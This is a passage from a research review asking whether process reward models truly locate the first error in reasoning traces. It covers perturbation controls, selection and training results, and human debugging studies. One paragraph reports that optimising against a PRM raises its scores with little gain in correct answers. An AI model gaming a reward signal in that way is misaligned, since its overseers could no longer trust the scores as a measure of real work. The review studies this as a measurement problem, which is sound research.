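| 1 | 5 × 12 = 50 | 5 × 12 = 60 | Multiplying 5 by 12 gives 50 | 5 × 12 = 60 |
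| 2 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 60 − 15 = 45 | 50 − 15 = 35 | 60 − 15 = 35 |
| 3 | 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.67 | 45 ÷ 3 = 15 | 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.67 | 35 ÷ 3 ≈ 11.67 |
| 4 | Each friend gets 11 | Each friend gets 15 | Each friend gets 11 | Each friend gets 11 |
| First error | Step 1 | None | Step 1 | Step 2 |

Correcting step 1 alone would move the first error to step 2, where the 50 would now be unexplained, so the cleanest comparison is between step 1's scores before and after the correction. In the running example, the score should rise from 0.70 to about 0.95, the score of step 0. Recomputing the later steps, as in the table, then makes it possible to check that no other alarm remains.

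The relocated trace contains the same slip, a result ten too low, but in the subtraction. Steps 3 and 4 are identical to the original, so a PRM that flags an error only when the fraction of a pen appears will flag step 3 in both traces.

Suppose we test four imaginary PRMs, each of which follows one simple rule. The table shows where each would place the first error.

| What the PRM responds to | Original | Repaired | Reworded | Relocated |
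|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculations | Step 1 | None | Step 1 | Step 2 |
| The usual position of errors | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 1 |
| Fractions of a pen | Step 3 | None | Step 3 | Step 3 |
| Equations without words | Step 1 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 1 |

On the original trace alone, three of the four look equally good. The repair exposes the PRM that relies on position and the one that penalizes bare equations. But the PRM that flags fractions passes, because correcting the multiplication also removes the fraction. Changing the product to 51 instead would remove the fraction but keep the error, because 51 − 15 is 36 and 36 ÷ 3 is exactly 12.

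A PRM can pass the repair and relocation controls by detecting the editor's style instead of the error. If it flags steps because GPT-4o wrote them, the flag will disappear when the original step is restored and move when GPT-4o plants the error elsewhere. To test for this, the same editor should also reword some correct steps without changing their meaning. A good PRM should not flag them.

Studies that repair a step and then let an AI system continue need another kind of placebo, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests explanations of failed agent runs by going back to a suspect action, replacing it and letting the agent carry on. It compares the result with a run that repeats the *original* action and then continues afresh. A PRM normally gives the same text the same score, so a PRM test that involves no new continuation doesn't need this control.

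*EDIT* (2026), which studies language models that grade students' work, shows that rewriting a step can fix a failed attempt even when that step didn't cause the failure. Its method chose a step to rewrite in each failed grading attempt, sampled four continuations and checked whether any reached the correct mark. This worked 33.5% of the time on biology answers, compared with 30.0% for steps chosen at random from similar positions. On history answers, the rates were 22.0% and 16.6%. The method did better than chance, but most of its successful repairs don't show that it had found the step that caused the failure.

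*Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (2025) applies a rewording control to code. It plants a fault, checks whether a language model can find it, then adds misleading comments or unused code, or reorders functions. These edits don't change how the program behaves, so the model should still find the fault. The study keeps only faults that at least one model found before the edits. This removes faults that may be impossible to find, but probably also some that are just hard.

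### EST-PRM and edits that leave correctness unchanged

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs by applying rewording edits to 4,687 traces. They added steps that restated or checked earlier work, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly". None of these edits should change whether the final answer is right. They measured how much each kind of edit weakened the correlation between a PRM's score for the whole trace and the correctness of the answer. They also counted the traces whose score rose by more than 10%.

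| PRM | Correlation before edits | Loss: added steps | Loss: reordering | Loss: confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |

Among the PRMs, reordering was the most damaging edit for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while added steps did the most damage to Qwen and DeepSeek. RLHFlow's score had little relation to correctness even before the edits. Adding confident phrases, the edit closest to a pure change of style, had almost no effect on any correlation. The correlation for an 8-billion-parameter Llama critic fell by at most 0.014 under any edit.

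The reordering results are the least certain. Human checkers found that 11.3% of a sample of reordered traces no longer made sense. The team says it filtered out invalid cases, but it removed only about 6% of the original 5,000 traces for all reasons combined. Some bad reorderings therefore probably remained, and a PRM should lower its score for those.

A change in the whole-trace score also needn't affect the predicted location. The pens trace has an average score of 0.54. If we add a restatement at the end and the PRM gives it 0.95, the average rises to

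(5 × 0.54 + 0.95) ÷ 6 = 0.61

That is a rise of 13%, enough for Shihab and colleagues to count it as inflated. But the original five scores haven't changed, and a threshold of 0.75 still marks step 1 as the first error. The Qwen PRM's 47.6% inflation rate under added steps is a problem for anyone who ranks solutions by such an average, but it isn't evidence that the PRM stops detecting errors.

Shihab's team deliberately corrupted half of the traces, always in the middle. The data could be used to test whether a PRM locates the error, but a PRM that always picked the middle step would do very well.

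### Do reward models check the problem?

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, left the solution unchanged but removed the question, replaced it with another or changed its numbers. They then measured how much the final step's score changed. Removing the question had the smallest effect, and changing its numbers had the largest. They conclude that reward models mainly check whether a solution is coherent and don't really understand the problem.

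The small effect of removing the question is only weak evidence that the models ignore it. A solution usually repeats the facts it needs, as step 0 of the pens trace does with "5 boxes" and "5 × 12 pens", so a reader without the question could still find the wrong multiplication. The large effect of changed numbers suggests that the models compare the solution with the question when they have one. Also, the main measure was the absolute change in score, which doesn't show whether the score fell, as it should when the question doesn't match the solution.

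Still, a PRM that mostly checks consistency would create a problem for planted errors. Suppose a researcher changes step 1 to "5 × 12 = 50" and leaves "60 − 15 = 45" after it. The PRM can detect at step 2 that the 60 doesn't match the 50, without checking the multiplication. Recomputing the later steps, as Chi and Wang do, removes this mismatch.

### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of edit to ProcessBench solutions in *Reward Under Attack*. Four changed only the style, by rephrasing, adding words, cutting words, or changing the order within a step. The other four removed the question, replaced it with another, changed its numbers, or added an unfounded assumption to the solution. The table shows the average change in the score of the whole solution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

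| Edit | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Style edits | −0.01 to −0.03 | −0.02 to −0.04 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question swapped | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |

In the paper's main text, the Qwen PRM mostly kept its high scores when the question was swapped for an unrelated one, while Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8. The table's averages, taken from the appendix, are hard to reconcile with this, especially for Skywork. It is therefore unclear which PRM did worse, but in both accounts, at least one often accepted a solution to the wrong problem.

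Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs are "fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers". Their edits only partly support this. Changing the numbers in the question leaves the solution equally fluent, so a detector of fluency alone would show no drop. Yet this edit produced the largest drops for both PRMs.

The style edits had a tiny effect on scores, but this doesn't settle whether PRMs reward fluency, because the edited solutions were still fluent. A better test would pair correct but clumsy steps with fluent but wrong ones. The team also checked pairs by hand only if the score had changed by more than 0.5, and could then discard them. This could remove large score changes but not small ones, so it may have made the PRMs look slightly less sensitive to style than they are.

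The study's other experiments are stronger evidence for the conclusion. They showed that optimising against a PRM can raise its scores a great deal with little or no gain in correct answers. Such a PRM is easy to exploit, but it could still be useful for finding errors in solutions that were not optimised against it.

None of these edits tested whether the PRMs could locate the first error. The team used the last step's score for Skywork and the lowest score for Qwen, and neither can be used to tell which step caused the drop. Changing the numbers in a question could make a good localization test. For example, the repaired pens trace is correct, but if the question is changed to say that each box holds 14 pens, the first error is step 0, "5 boxes hold 5 × 12 pens". If one PRM gave step 0 a score of 0.1 and another gave only step 4 a score of 0.1, the lowest score would fall by the same amount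 for both, but only the first PRM would have found the error.

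## What better answers show about finding errors

The main evidence in most papers that introduce a PRM is that using it for selection, search or training leads to better answers. A PRM can help with all three without identifying where a solution went wrong.

### Why a forecast is enough

In a best-of-N test, where the PRM picks one of N solutions, the ideal score is the probability that the final answer is right. A PRM could give every step of a solution that same score and still make the best choice. Search needs the same probability for unfinished solutions, and training benefits from any reward that favours solutions likely to reach the right answer.

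As with continuation labels, even a wrong step can deserve a high forecast if the language model usually goes on to correct it.

Suppose PRM A and the invented PRM C each choose between the pens trace, which ends in 11, and its repaired version, which ends in 15. Both give every step of the repaired version 0.90. On the flawed trace, PRM C gives the same scores as PRM A, but with the last four in reverse order.

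| | Step 0 | Step 1 (error) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | First step below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM A | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.015 | Step 3 |
| PRM C | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.015 | Step 1 |
| Either, repaired trace | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | None |

Both PRMs pick the right answer, but only PRM C finds the multiplication error. Ranking by the average, lowest or last score instead of the product gives the same choice.

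Jia and colleagues had a similar problem with the version of their PRM that gave meaningful outputs only at the end of a solution. They attribute this to the last score already being based on the whole solution, so the model could predict the outcome from that score and ignore the others.

### Where the two kinds of test part

Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on the PRMs they had trained on labels from different sources. The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven sets of problems.

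| Source of training labels | Best of 8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations (own data) | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows are in opposite orders on the two tests. I wouldn't read much into the reversal, because the best-of-8 scores differ so little. The more important result is that PRMs almost 28 points apart at finding errors are within 1.6 points of one another at picking answers. A majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and ignores the steps, scored 66.2, higher than all four.

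Zhang's team think best-of-N also rewards PRMs for tolerating errors. One version of the pens trace contains the mistake "5 × 12 = 61" but still ends in the correct answer, 15. If a PRM spots the mistake and prefers another solution, its best-of-N score can't rise and may fall.

In *SPRM*, Bao and colleagues separately tested first-error localization with ProcessBench, credit assignment with PRMBench and answer selection with best-of-N. The last column below gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems with 64 solutions each. PQM is an earlier PRM that learns to rank steps.

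| | First error (ProcessBench) | Credit (PRMBench) | Selection (best of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPRM | 60.0 | 62.4 | 90.0 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 55.0 | 59.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 37.3 | 43.3 | 81.3 |
| Math-Shepherd | 31.9 | 46.6 | 68.8 |
| PQM | 19.2 | 20.3 | 67.4 |
| Majority vote | – | – | 90.0 |

SPRM leads the other PRMs on all three tests, so the abilities can go together, but among the other PRMs they mostly don't. Skywork's PRM is far better than the PRM800K model at selection and far worse at finding errors. PQM is barely above guessing on ProcessBench but selects almost as well as the PRM800K model. Across the eight PRMs other than SPRM with scores on both tests, the rank correlation between ProcessBench and selection is only about 0.2.

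The selection scores of the weaker PRMs call for some caution. The PRM800K model scored exactly 67.8 both when choosing from 4 solutions and when choosing from 64, which is odd because a larger pool should usually change some of its choices. In Zhang's experiment, a PRM trained on the same labels came within 0.2 points of majority voting on MATH. The two experiments used solutions from different models, and Zheng and colleagues had warned that best-of-N results depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions.

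Bao's team also used their PRM, SPRM, to train a small language model on MATH problems. After 150 training steps, the model solved 70.0% of test problems, compared with 65.2% when the reward depended only on final answers. With OVM, which copies the outcome label to every step, it solved only 58.2%, so a bad step reward led to worse results than no step reward. SPRM is better than OVM at both finding errors and selection, so the result doesn't show which ability helped.

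They then retrained SPRM to score computer programs, treating each function as a step. Picking from 32 candidates, it solved 52.1% of 134 problems, about five more than OVM, which solved 48.6%. This is evidence that the method can select programs, but not that it can identify the faulty function.

### PRM guidance for reasoning models

If good selection is weak evidence that a PRM finds errors, then bad selection is weak evidence that it doesn't. That caution applies to a negative result from Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026). *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM to guide seven language models. At each step, the language model wrote five candidate continuations, and the program kept the one the PRM scored highest.

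Four of the seven language models were ordinary math models. The other three were reasoning models, which write long passages trying, questioning and checking ideas before they answer. The table shows accuracy from one attempt without guidance, followed by accuracy with guidance.

| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11% → 18.8% | 36% → 48.0% | 11% → 19.5% |
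| Mathstral-7B | 17% → 24.6% | 40% → 54.6% | 11% → 16.2% |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19% → 21.6% | 43% → 52.2% | 10% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30% → 36.4% | 66% → 68.8% | 24% → 25.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51% → 48.4% | 74% → 72.8% | 34% → 29.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47% → 46.1% | 72% → 70.0% | 15% → 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24% → 41.5% | 54% → 49.4% | 15% → 14.0% |

Guidance improved every result for the ordinary models. For reasoning models, it lowered eight of the nine results but greatly improved the ninth, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that guidance consistently fails them. Most of the drops are small enough that each could be due to chance, though eight drops out of nine are harder to explain that way. It seems safer to conclude that guidance doesn't reliably help reasoning models than that it harms them.

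To find out why, Dontsov's team used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to predict the PRM's score from the activity in one of its layers. For steps written by ordinary models, the early layers were almost no help, and prediction improved only in the second half of the network. For steps written by reasoning models, the probe explained over 60% of the variation in scores at every layer from the second on. Early layers mostly reflect the surface of a text, so the team suspects that the PRM was judging the reasoning models' steps by their style.

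They also trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a middle layer, they picked the 50 features that responded most consistently to text from reasoning models rather than ordinary ones. Forty of these responded to formatting and characters, such as spacing, punctuation and unusual symbols, and ten to mathematical content.

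The 80% figure covers only 50 of 32,768 features, chosen because they distinguish two kinds of text that differ conspicuously in style. We would therefore expect most of them to be stylistic even if the PRM checks the mathematics. The probes also show only that surface cues correlate with the score, not that they cause it. A more direct test would be to switch off the 40 stylistic features, or reword steps without changing their content, and measure how the scores change.

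The experiment also didn't test whether the PRM could find an error. Reasoning models often repair their own mistakes, so steering them away from a wrong step helps less. Many of their "steps" are remarks such as "let me check that", and choosing the best of five such remarks may not matter. *Challenges in Inference-Time Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes another way guidance can fail, in which a larger search reaches unfamiliar partial solutions that the PRM wrongly scores highly. A PRM with this weakness might still locate errors well in ordinary solutions.

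### Correcting a trace from a known location

Some uses do depend on locating the error. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) separated finding a mistake from correcting it. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces by PaLM 2, a Google language model, on five kinds of task, such as sorting words and tracking objects as they change places. Each trace was labeled with the location of its first mistake, if any. GPT-4, the best model they tested, correctly located the first mistake or reported that there was none in only 52.9% of traces.

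Then they gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake. Their program cut the trace just before it, sampled up to eight replacements for the wrong step, took one that differed from the original, and let the model continue from there. They repeated this with random locations. The table shows how many wrong answers became right.

| Task | True location | Random location | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
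| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 23.5 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 15.3 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 12.9 |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.8 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 7.5 |

The true location helped on every task, but on four of the five, a random location helped about half as much or more. Without the random column, a reader would credit the true location with repairs that came from trying again. A random draw could also be "no mistake", in which case the program left the trace alone, so a control that always retried might have done even better.

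Retrying can also spoil a right answer. On the shuffled-objects task, Tyen's team calculate that the procedure would raise a model's accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%. They also simulated error finders of varying accuracy. On most tasks, the finder had to be right 60–70% of the time before retrying fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. A small classifier they trained reached at most 38% accuracy.

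Later results only partly support the first half of the paper's title. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) still found that models had trouble locating the first error in students' solutions, even when given a reference solution. But o1-mini had already located most of the errors in ProcessBench, and GPT-5 later located most of the errors in the harder Hard2Verify proofs. Reasoning models also correct many mistakes before anyone points them out. Researchers therefore need to measure again how much it helps to tell a model where an error is, using current models and the errors they still make.

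### Training that spares the correct steps

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the location of the first reasoning error to train models. It builds on GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers. When some attempts at a problem succeed and others fail, GRPO penalizes every step of the failed attempts, including the correct ones. The new method uses the PRM to locate the first error and gives partial reward to the text before it. In the pens trace, step 0 should earn some reward, but "5 × 12 = 50" should not.

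The method used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM and took the first step scoring below 0.8 as the error. On the 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong final answers, this rule located the error exactly in 63.2% of cases, placed it too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. Liu's team count all but the late predictions as harmless, since only those reward a wrong step. By that measure, 92.7% of the results are harmless, but a PRM that always placed the error at step 0 would score 100% and leave no correct steps to reward.

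Across eight sets of competition and other mathematics problems, the method raised average accuracy over GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points, depending on the language model. A rival method that added the average PRM score to the reward did worse than GRPO for all three models. A likely reason is that PRM scores are often poorly aligned with final correctness, as *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps* (Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) points out. Using the scores to locate an error seems to work better than adding their average to the reward.

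How much the *accuracy* of the location contributed is less clear. For the smallest base model, the averages were:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7% |
| GRPO without one normalization step | 34.0% |
| Reward for everything before the predicted error | 34.4% |
| The same, minus a stretch of text before the error | 35.4% |

The new method also drops the normalization step, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Rewarding everything up to the predicted error raised that baseline's score by only 0.4 points. The language model had learned to split its work into many tiny steps, which brought more text under the reward. Ending the rewarded text earlier, by the length of the problem statement, added another full point, so the deliberately less exact boundary worked better.

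In a preliminary experiment, the team took 30 competition problems and found eight that a model failed in all 32 attempts but solved at least once when it continued from the correct beginning of a failed solution. This is weaker evidence for saving those beginnings than it seems, because each one got 32 continuations, giving a problem with 32 failures up to 1,024 further attempts. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of attempts and include restarts from random places.

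### A location-swap test

A variant of Tyen's random control would directly test whether a PRM's predicted error locations are useful. The same language model can retry failed traces with known first errors from three places: the true location, the PRM's prediction, and the PRM's prediction for a different trace of about the same length. Swapped predictions are a better control than locations chosen uniformly at random because they fall just as early or late as the PRM's own predictions. If the PRM has only learned where errors usually fall, its predictions will help no more than the swapped ones.

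Every retry needs the same number of attempts, and a "no error" prediction should count as a failure to repair. The result is the share of the possible benefit that the PRM delivers:

(repairs from predicted − repairs from swapped) ÷ (repairs from true − repairs from swapped)

Suppose that giving the true error location repairs 44% of traces, giving the swapped one repairs 20%, and giving the one the PRM predicts repairs 35%. The PRM's prediction then achieves (35 − 20) ÷ (44 − 20), or about 63%, of the improvement over the swapped location that a perfect prediction would. If the true location hardly beats the swapped one, we can't tell from this task whether any PRM is useful, however high its score on ProcessBench.

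Cutting the trace at the predicted error and continuing from there doesn't penalize predictions that are too early. A second version of the test could keep the whole trace, tell the model that the predicted step is wrong, and ask for a correction. If the prediction were too early, the model would be told that a correct step is wrong and might change it. In training, the same comparison could be made by running Liu's method with true, predicted and swapped error locations. The correct beginning averaged 34% of a failed solution by the PRM's estimate, so a run that rewards the first third of each failed solution would be an easy extra control.

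Automated program repair is a precedent, but it has tests to check each fix. A typical repair tool takes a ranked list of suspicious locations, tries changes at each and runs the tests until a version passes. A fault in tenth place therefore slows the repair but need not prevent it. The 2020 assessment of repair tools showed that a correct patch can even be somewhere else. Someone repairing a trace outside a benchmark usually has no test to check whether a retry worked, so they can't just go down the list. It therefore matters more that the first location is right and that a verdict that there is nothing to repair is reliable.

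## Whether being shown the location helps people

A retry program only needs to know where to cut the solution, but a person shown the same place still has to recognise what is wrong there. Software researchers were slow to test whether people do. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, found only a handful of user studies of debugging tools from the previous 30 years, with fewer than 100 participants in total. Their own experiment is now widely cited as a warning that a good ranking may not help the programmer who uses it.

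### Two bugs and a ranked list

Graduate students at Georgia Tech worked on two Java programs with one bug each. In a 2,403-line version of Tetris, the square block rose up the screen when the player rotated it. In NanoXML, a 4,408-line library that reads XML files, the program stopped and reported that a closing tag did not match its opening tag. Students had 30 minutes per bug to find the cause and propose a fix. The tool was a list of statements ranked by their Tarantula scores, and clicking on a statement opened it in the code editor.

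In the main experiment, one group of the 24 students used the tool for Tetris and an ordinary debugger for NanoXML, and the other group did the reverse.

| Average time (minutes:seconds) | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |
| Tetris, best performers only | 8:51 | 14:28 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. The best performers were the ten students who fixed both bugs, which is an awkward definition because the tool may have affected who finished. But a pilot with 34 students also found that tool users were faster on Tetris, so the gain on the easy bug is probably real.

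In a follow-up, ten more students used the tool for both bugs. For half of the students, the researchers moved the faulty statement to a different place in the list.

| | Original rank | Time | Altered rank | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 7 | 10:12 | 35 | 12:36 |
| NanoXML | 83 | 15:12 | 16 | 18:30 |

Neither change made a significant difference. The students with the altered lists were slower on both bugs, even though the change should have helped them with NanoXML. With five students in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so this is weak evidence that rank doesn't matter.

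A worse rank may have done little harm because statements higher on the list could still lead students close to the fault. According to the logs, four of the students whose list had the Tetris fault in 35th place visited the third-ranked statement, which was in the same function as the fault. A PRM's flag that comes one step late could help in the same way. A reader who goes to step 2 of the pens trace finds "50 − 15" and only has to look one line up to see where the 50 came from.

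The tool may also have helped students avoid fixes that left the fault in place. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of ways the square block can be turned. Quite a few students left that setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the block stopped rising, but no tool user proposed this kind of fix. Step 4 of the pens trace similarly rounds away the fraction of a pen and leaves the multiplication unchanged.

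### Perfect bug understanding

EXAM and similar measures count the statements a developer reads before reaching the fault. Stopping there is reasonable only if a developer can look at the faulty statement by itself, see that it is wrong, understand why and know how to correct it. Parnin and Orso call this assumption perfect bug understanding.

They tested it with the logs of the ten students in the main experiment who had clicked on the faulty statement. The rest of the 24 either never clicked on it or left no usable log. One of the ten stopped using the tool then, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average, or 61% of their time. Reaching the faulty line clearly did not finish the task for most of them, though some of those ten minutes may have been well spent, since the students also had to write a fix, and reading other statements can help a person work out why a line is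 wrong.

An eye-tracking study supports the same conclusion. Smith, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Human Attention During Localization of Memory Bugs in C Programs*, had 21 programmers look for up to eight bugs in three large C programs by reading the code without running it, with up to 30 minutes for each bug. Only about 18% of their answers got the location fully right. In many of the unsuccessful attempts, the programmer had looked at least briefly at a line that belonged in the correct answer without recognising it.

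One of these lines shows how easily that can happen. It releases the memory that holds a record about a device, which is an ordinary thing to do. But the record contained the program's only reference to a second block of memory, which the program should have released first, and you can't tell this from the line alone.

Programmers reread more in the more accurate attempts. About 59% of their eye fixations fell on words they looked at more than once, compared with 51% in the less accurate attempts. Rereading may be a result of success rather than a cause, because someone who suspects a line will naturally look at it again. The study shows that people can look at a fault without recognising it, but these programmers had no tool to point them to a line, and such a hint might make people look again.

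Reasoning steps vary just as much. The step "5 × 12 = 50" allows nearly perfect bug understanding, because almost anyone who looks at it will see the mistake. A step that treats 481 as prime looks fine until the reader divides by 13. In the proof that never covers the odd numbers, the steps about even numbers may all be true, so a flag on the step before the gap would point the reader to a correct statement. A benchmark gives a PRM the same credit for finding each of these three locations, but some would help a reader much more than others.

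### Students who gained nothing and professionals who gained a lot

Five years after the Georgia Tech experiment, two larger studies reached opposite conclusions. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Revisit of automatic debugging via human focus-tracking analysis*, gave 17 debugging tasks to 207 participants and tracked which parts of the code they focused on. The fault localization tool tended not to make debugging more efficient. Participants who looked at the code only briefly at first tended to debug inefficiently, and they usually just skimmed the statements the tool had flagged when they reached them later.

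The study adds that the tool "may even slightly weaken programmers' abilities in fault detection". This may be because people given a list of suspected faults tend to skip the careful first reading they need to judge it. If so, a PRM could have the same effect on someone who goes straight to the flagged step without reading the problem.

Xia, Bao and colleagues (2016) objected in *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful* that both earlier studies had used students and small programs. The programs in the 207-person study had 17 to 500 lines and artificial bugs, and a tool can save little searching in a 17-line program.

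For their own experiment, they recruited 36 professional developers from two Chinese outsourcing companies. They used 16 real bugs from four Java projects of 22,000 to 96,000 lines. Developers got a failing test and the passing tests but no description of the bug. Each developer worked on four bugs and was in one of three groups. One group had an "accurate" list of ten suspicious statements, with the fault in the first five places. Another had a "mediocre" list, with the fault in places six to ten. The third had no list. The developers with lists did not know which kind they had.

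| | Accurate list | Mediocre list | No list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 47 of 48 (98%) | 45 of 48 (94%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Average time for a successful fix | 11 minutes | 16 minutes | 26 minutes |

All the differences in time are statistically significant, though the tests probably overstate the certainty because each developer contributed up to four measurements, which are not independent. But the gaps are large, and the averages leave out failed attempts, which probably makes the group without a list look better than it was.

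One bug, in a mathematics library, was hard to find but easy to recognise, so knowing its location helped a lot. The program divided a whole number by 2 and lost the half when the number was odd. None of the three developers without a list fixed it. One of them suspected a loss of precision but couldn't tell which of the many calculations was responsible. The three with the accurate list fixed it in 7, 7.7 and 16 minutes. One of them paused the program at the statement ranked second on the list, saw a whole number where there should have been a fraction, and knew what was wrong.

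Xia and colleagues also found that developers fixed bugs faster with the accurate list than with the mediocre one, so rank mattered. They suggest that Parnin and Orso saw no such effect partly because ranks 83 and 16 are both too low to be useful. In Xia and colleagues' study, about three quarters of the developers with lists checked the first five statements in order, but only a third continued in order to the sixth.

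Xia and colleagues made the lists themselves rather than taking them from a real tool, which greatly limits what the experiment can show about harm. They put statements that the program had executed in random order, then moved the fault to a chosen place, always in the top ten. The other nine statements were random, and so probably easier to dismiss than the plausible suspects a real tool would pick. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test tools whose quality varies from bug to bug.

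Real tools vary a lot. In the study by Zou and colleagues, Ochiai put the fault in its top ten for only 44% of 357 real Java faults. The times above give a rough idea of what the other 56% could cost. A list with the fault in its top ten saved about 12.6 minutes on average, if we give the accurate and mediocre lists equal weight. A tool that produces such a list 44% of the time breaks even if each of its other lists wastes

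0.44 × 12.6 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 10 minutes

The tool is still well worth having if people give up on a bad list after two or three minutes, but not if they spend fifteen minutes trying to make sense of the wrong statements. The experiment did not measure how long people spend on a bad list.

### Locations and explanations

Many of the students at Georgia Tech wanted to know why a statement was on the list. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) tested whether an explanation is more useful than a location. Twenty developers from a graduate course each tried to fix three small web programs. They received two possible fault locations for one program, two possible explanations of the bug for another, and no hint for the third. Each pair listed a wrong item first and the right one second.

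| Hint | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 |
| Two locations | 13 of 20 |
| Two explanations | 16 of 20 |

The locations made no significant difference, but the explanations did. Developers succeeded 80% of the time with explanations and 55% of the time without a hint, or about one and a half times as often with explanations. The paper describes developers given explanations as six times more likely to succeed, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds were 16 to 4 with explanations and 11 to 9 without a hint, a ratio of 3.3. The ratio rises to 6.24 in a statistical model that adjusts for the task and for each developer's experience and knowledge.

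The explanations also contained more information than the locations. In one program, a JavaScript function returned a collection of page elements, but the code treated the result as a single element. Developers given the correct explanation read that they might be misusing the function and that it returns a collection "that you have to iterate over", which is most of the fix. The location only pointed to code, and the developers had no access to the internet. The experiment therefore shows that giving people information they lack helps them, which is less surprising than if a change of format alone had helped.

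The programs had only 36 to 45 lines, so there was little to search. Most reasoning traces on ProcessBench are also short. Reading a trace of five or ten steps takes little time, but the reader may be unable to recognise the error. A generative PRM or a critic model might help with that by writing a critique, while a PRM that outputs one number per step does not.

The debugging tool Whyline combines both kinds of help. The programmer clicks on part of the program's display and asks a question such as "why is this rectangle blue?", and the tool shows the statements responsible. Parnin and Orso describe a study in which 20 people worked on two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. Those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger.

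### Do location hints often mislead people?

The results fall into three groups, and some studies belong in more than one.

| Result | Study | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| No clear benefit | Parnin and Orso | Similar average times with and without the tool; no significant effect of rank |
| No clear benefit | Alaboudi and LaToza | 13 of 20 bugs fixed with locations, 11 of 20 without |
| No clear benefit | Xie, Liu and colleagues | No gain in efficiency |
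| Possible harm | Xie, Liu and colleagues | Fault detection perhaps slightly weaker |
| Benefit | Parnin and Orso | Best performers faster on the easy bug; no tool user patched only the symptom |
| Benefit | Xia and colleagues | More bugs fixed, in about half the time |
| Benefit | Alaboudi and LaToza | 16 of 20 bugs fixed with explanations, 11 of 20 without |

The claim that location hints often fail to help has reasonable support, at least for students and small programs. Even there, "no clear benefit" mostly means that the studies were too small to find one. Alaboudi and LaToza had 20 attempts with locations and 20 without. An experiment would need about 370 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 55% to 65%.

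The claim that hints often mislead people has very little support. It rests mainly on one cautiously worded finding of an effect that the researchers call slight. The hypothesis experiment provides weaker evidence. In it, 60% of the developers given locations ended up with a correct explanation of the bug, compared with 75% of those without a hint. That difference isn't significant, and slightly more of the developers given locations fixed the bug.

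None of these experiments was designed to measure what happens when every location on the list is wrong. The closest case is NanoXML with the fault ranked 83rd, since few people read that far. Students who had that list were no slower than students without it. Several said they had abandoned the tool because it gave many false leads, which may be why it didn't slow them down. The developers who always saw a wrong location first did no worse either.

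More user studies would have settled some of this, but few followed. In *Revisiting the Practical Use of Automated Software Fault Localization Techniques*, Ang, Perez and colleagues (2017) reviewed the work that built on Parnin and Orso's study. They found new measures and better ways to present results, but described user studies as mostly unexplored.

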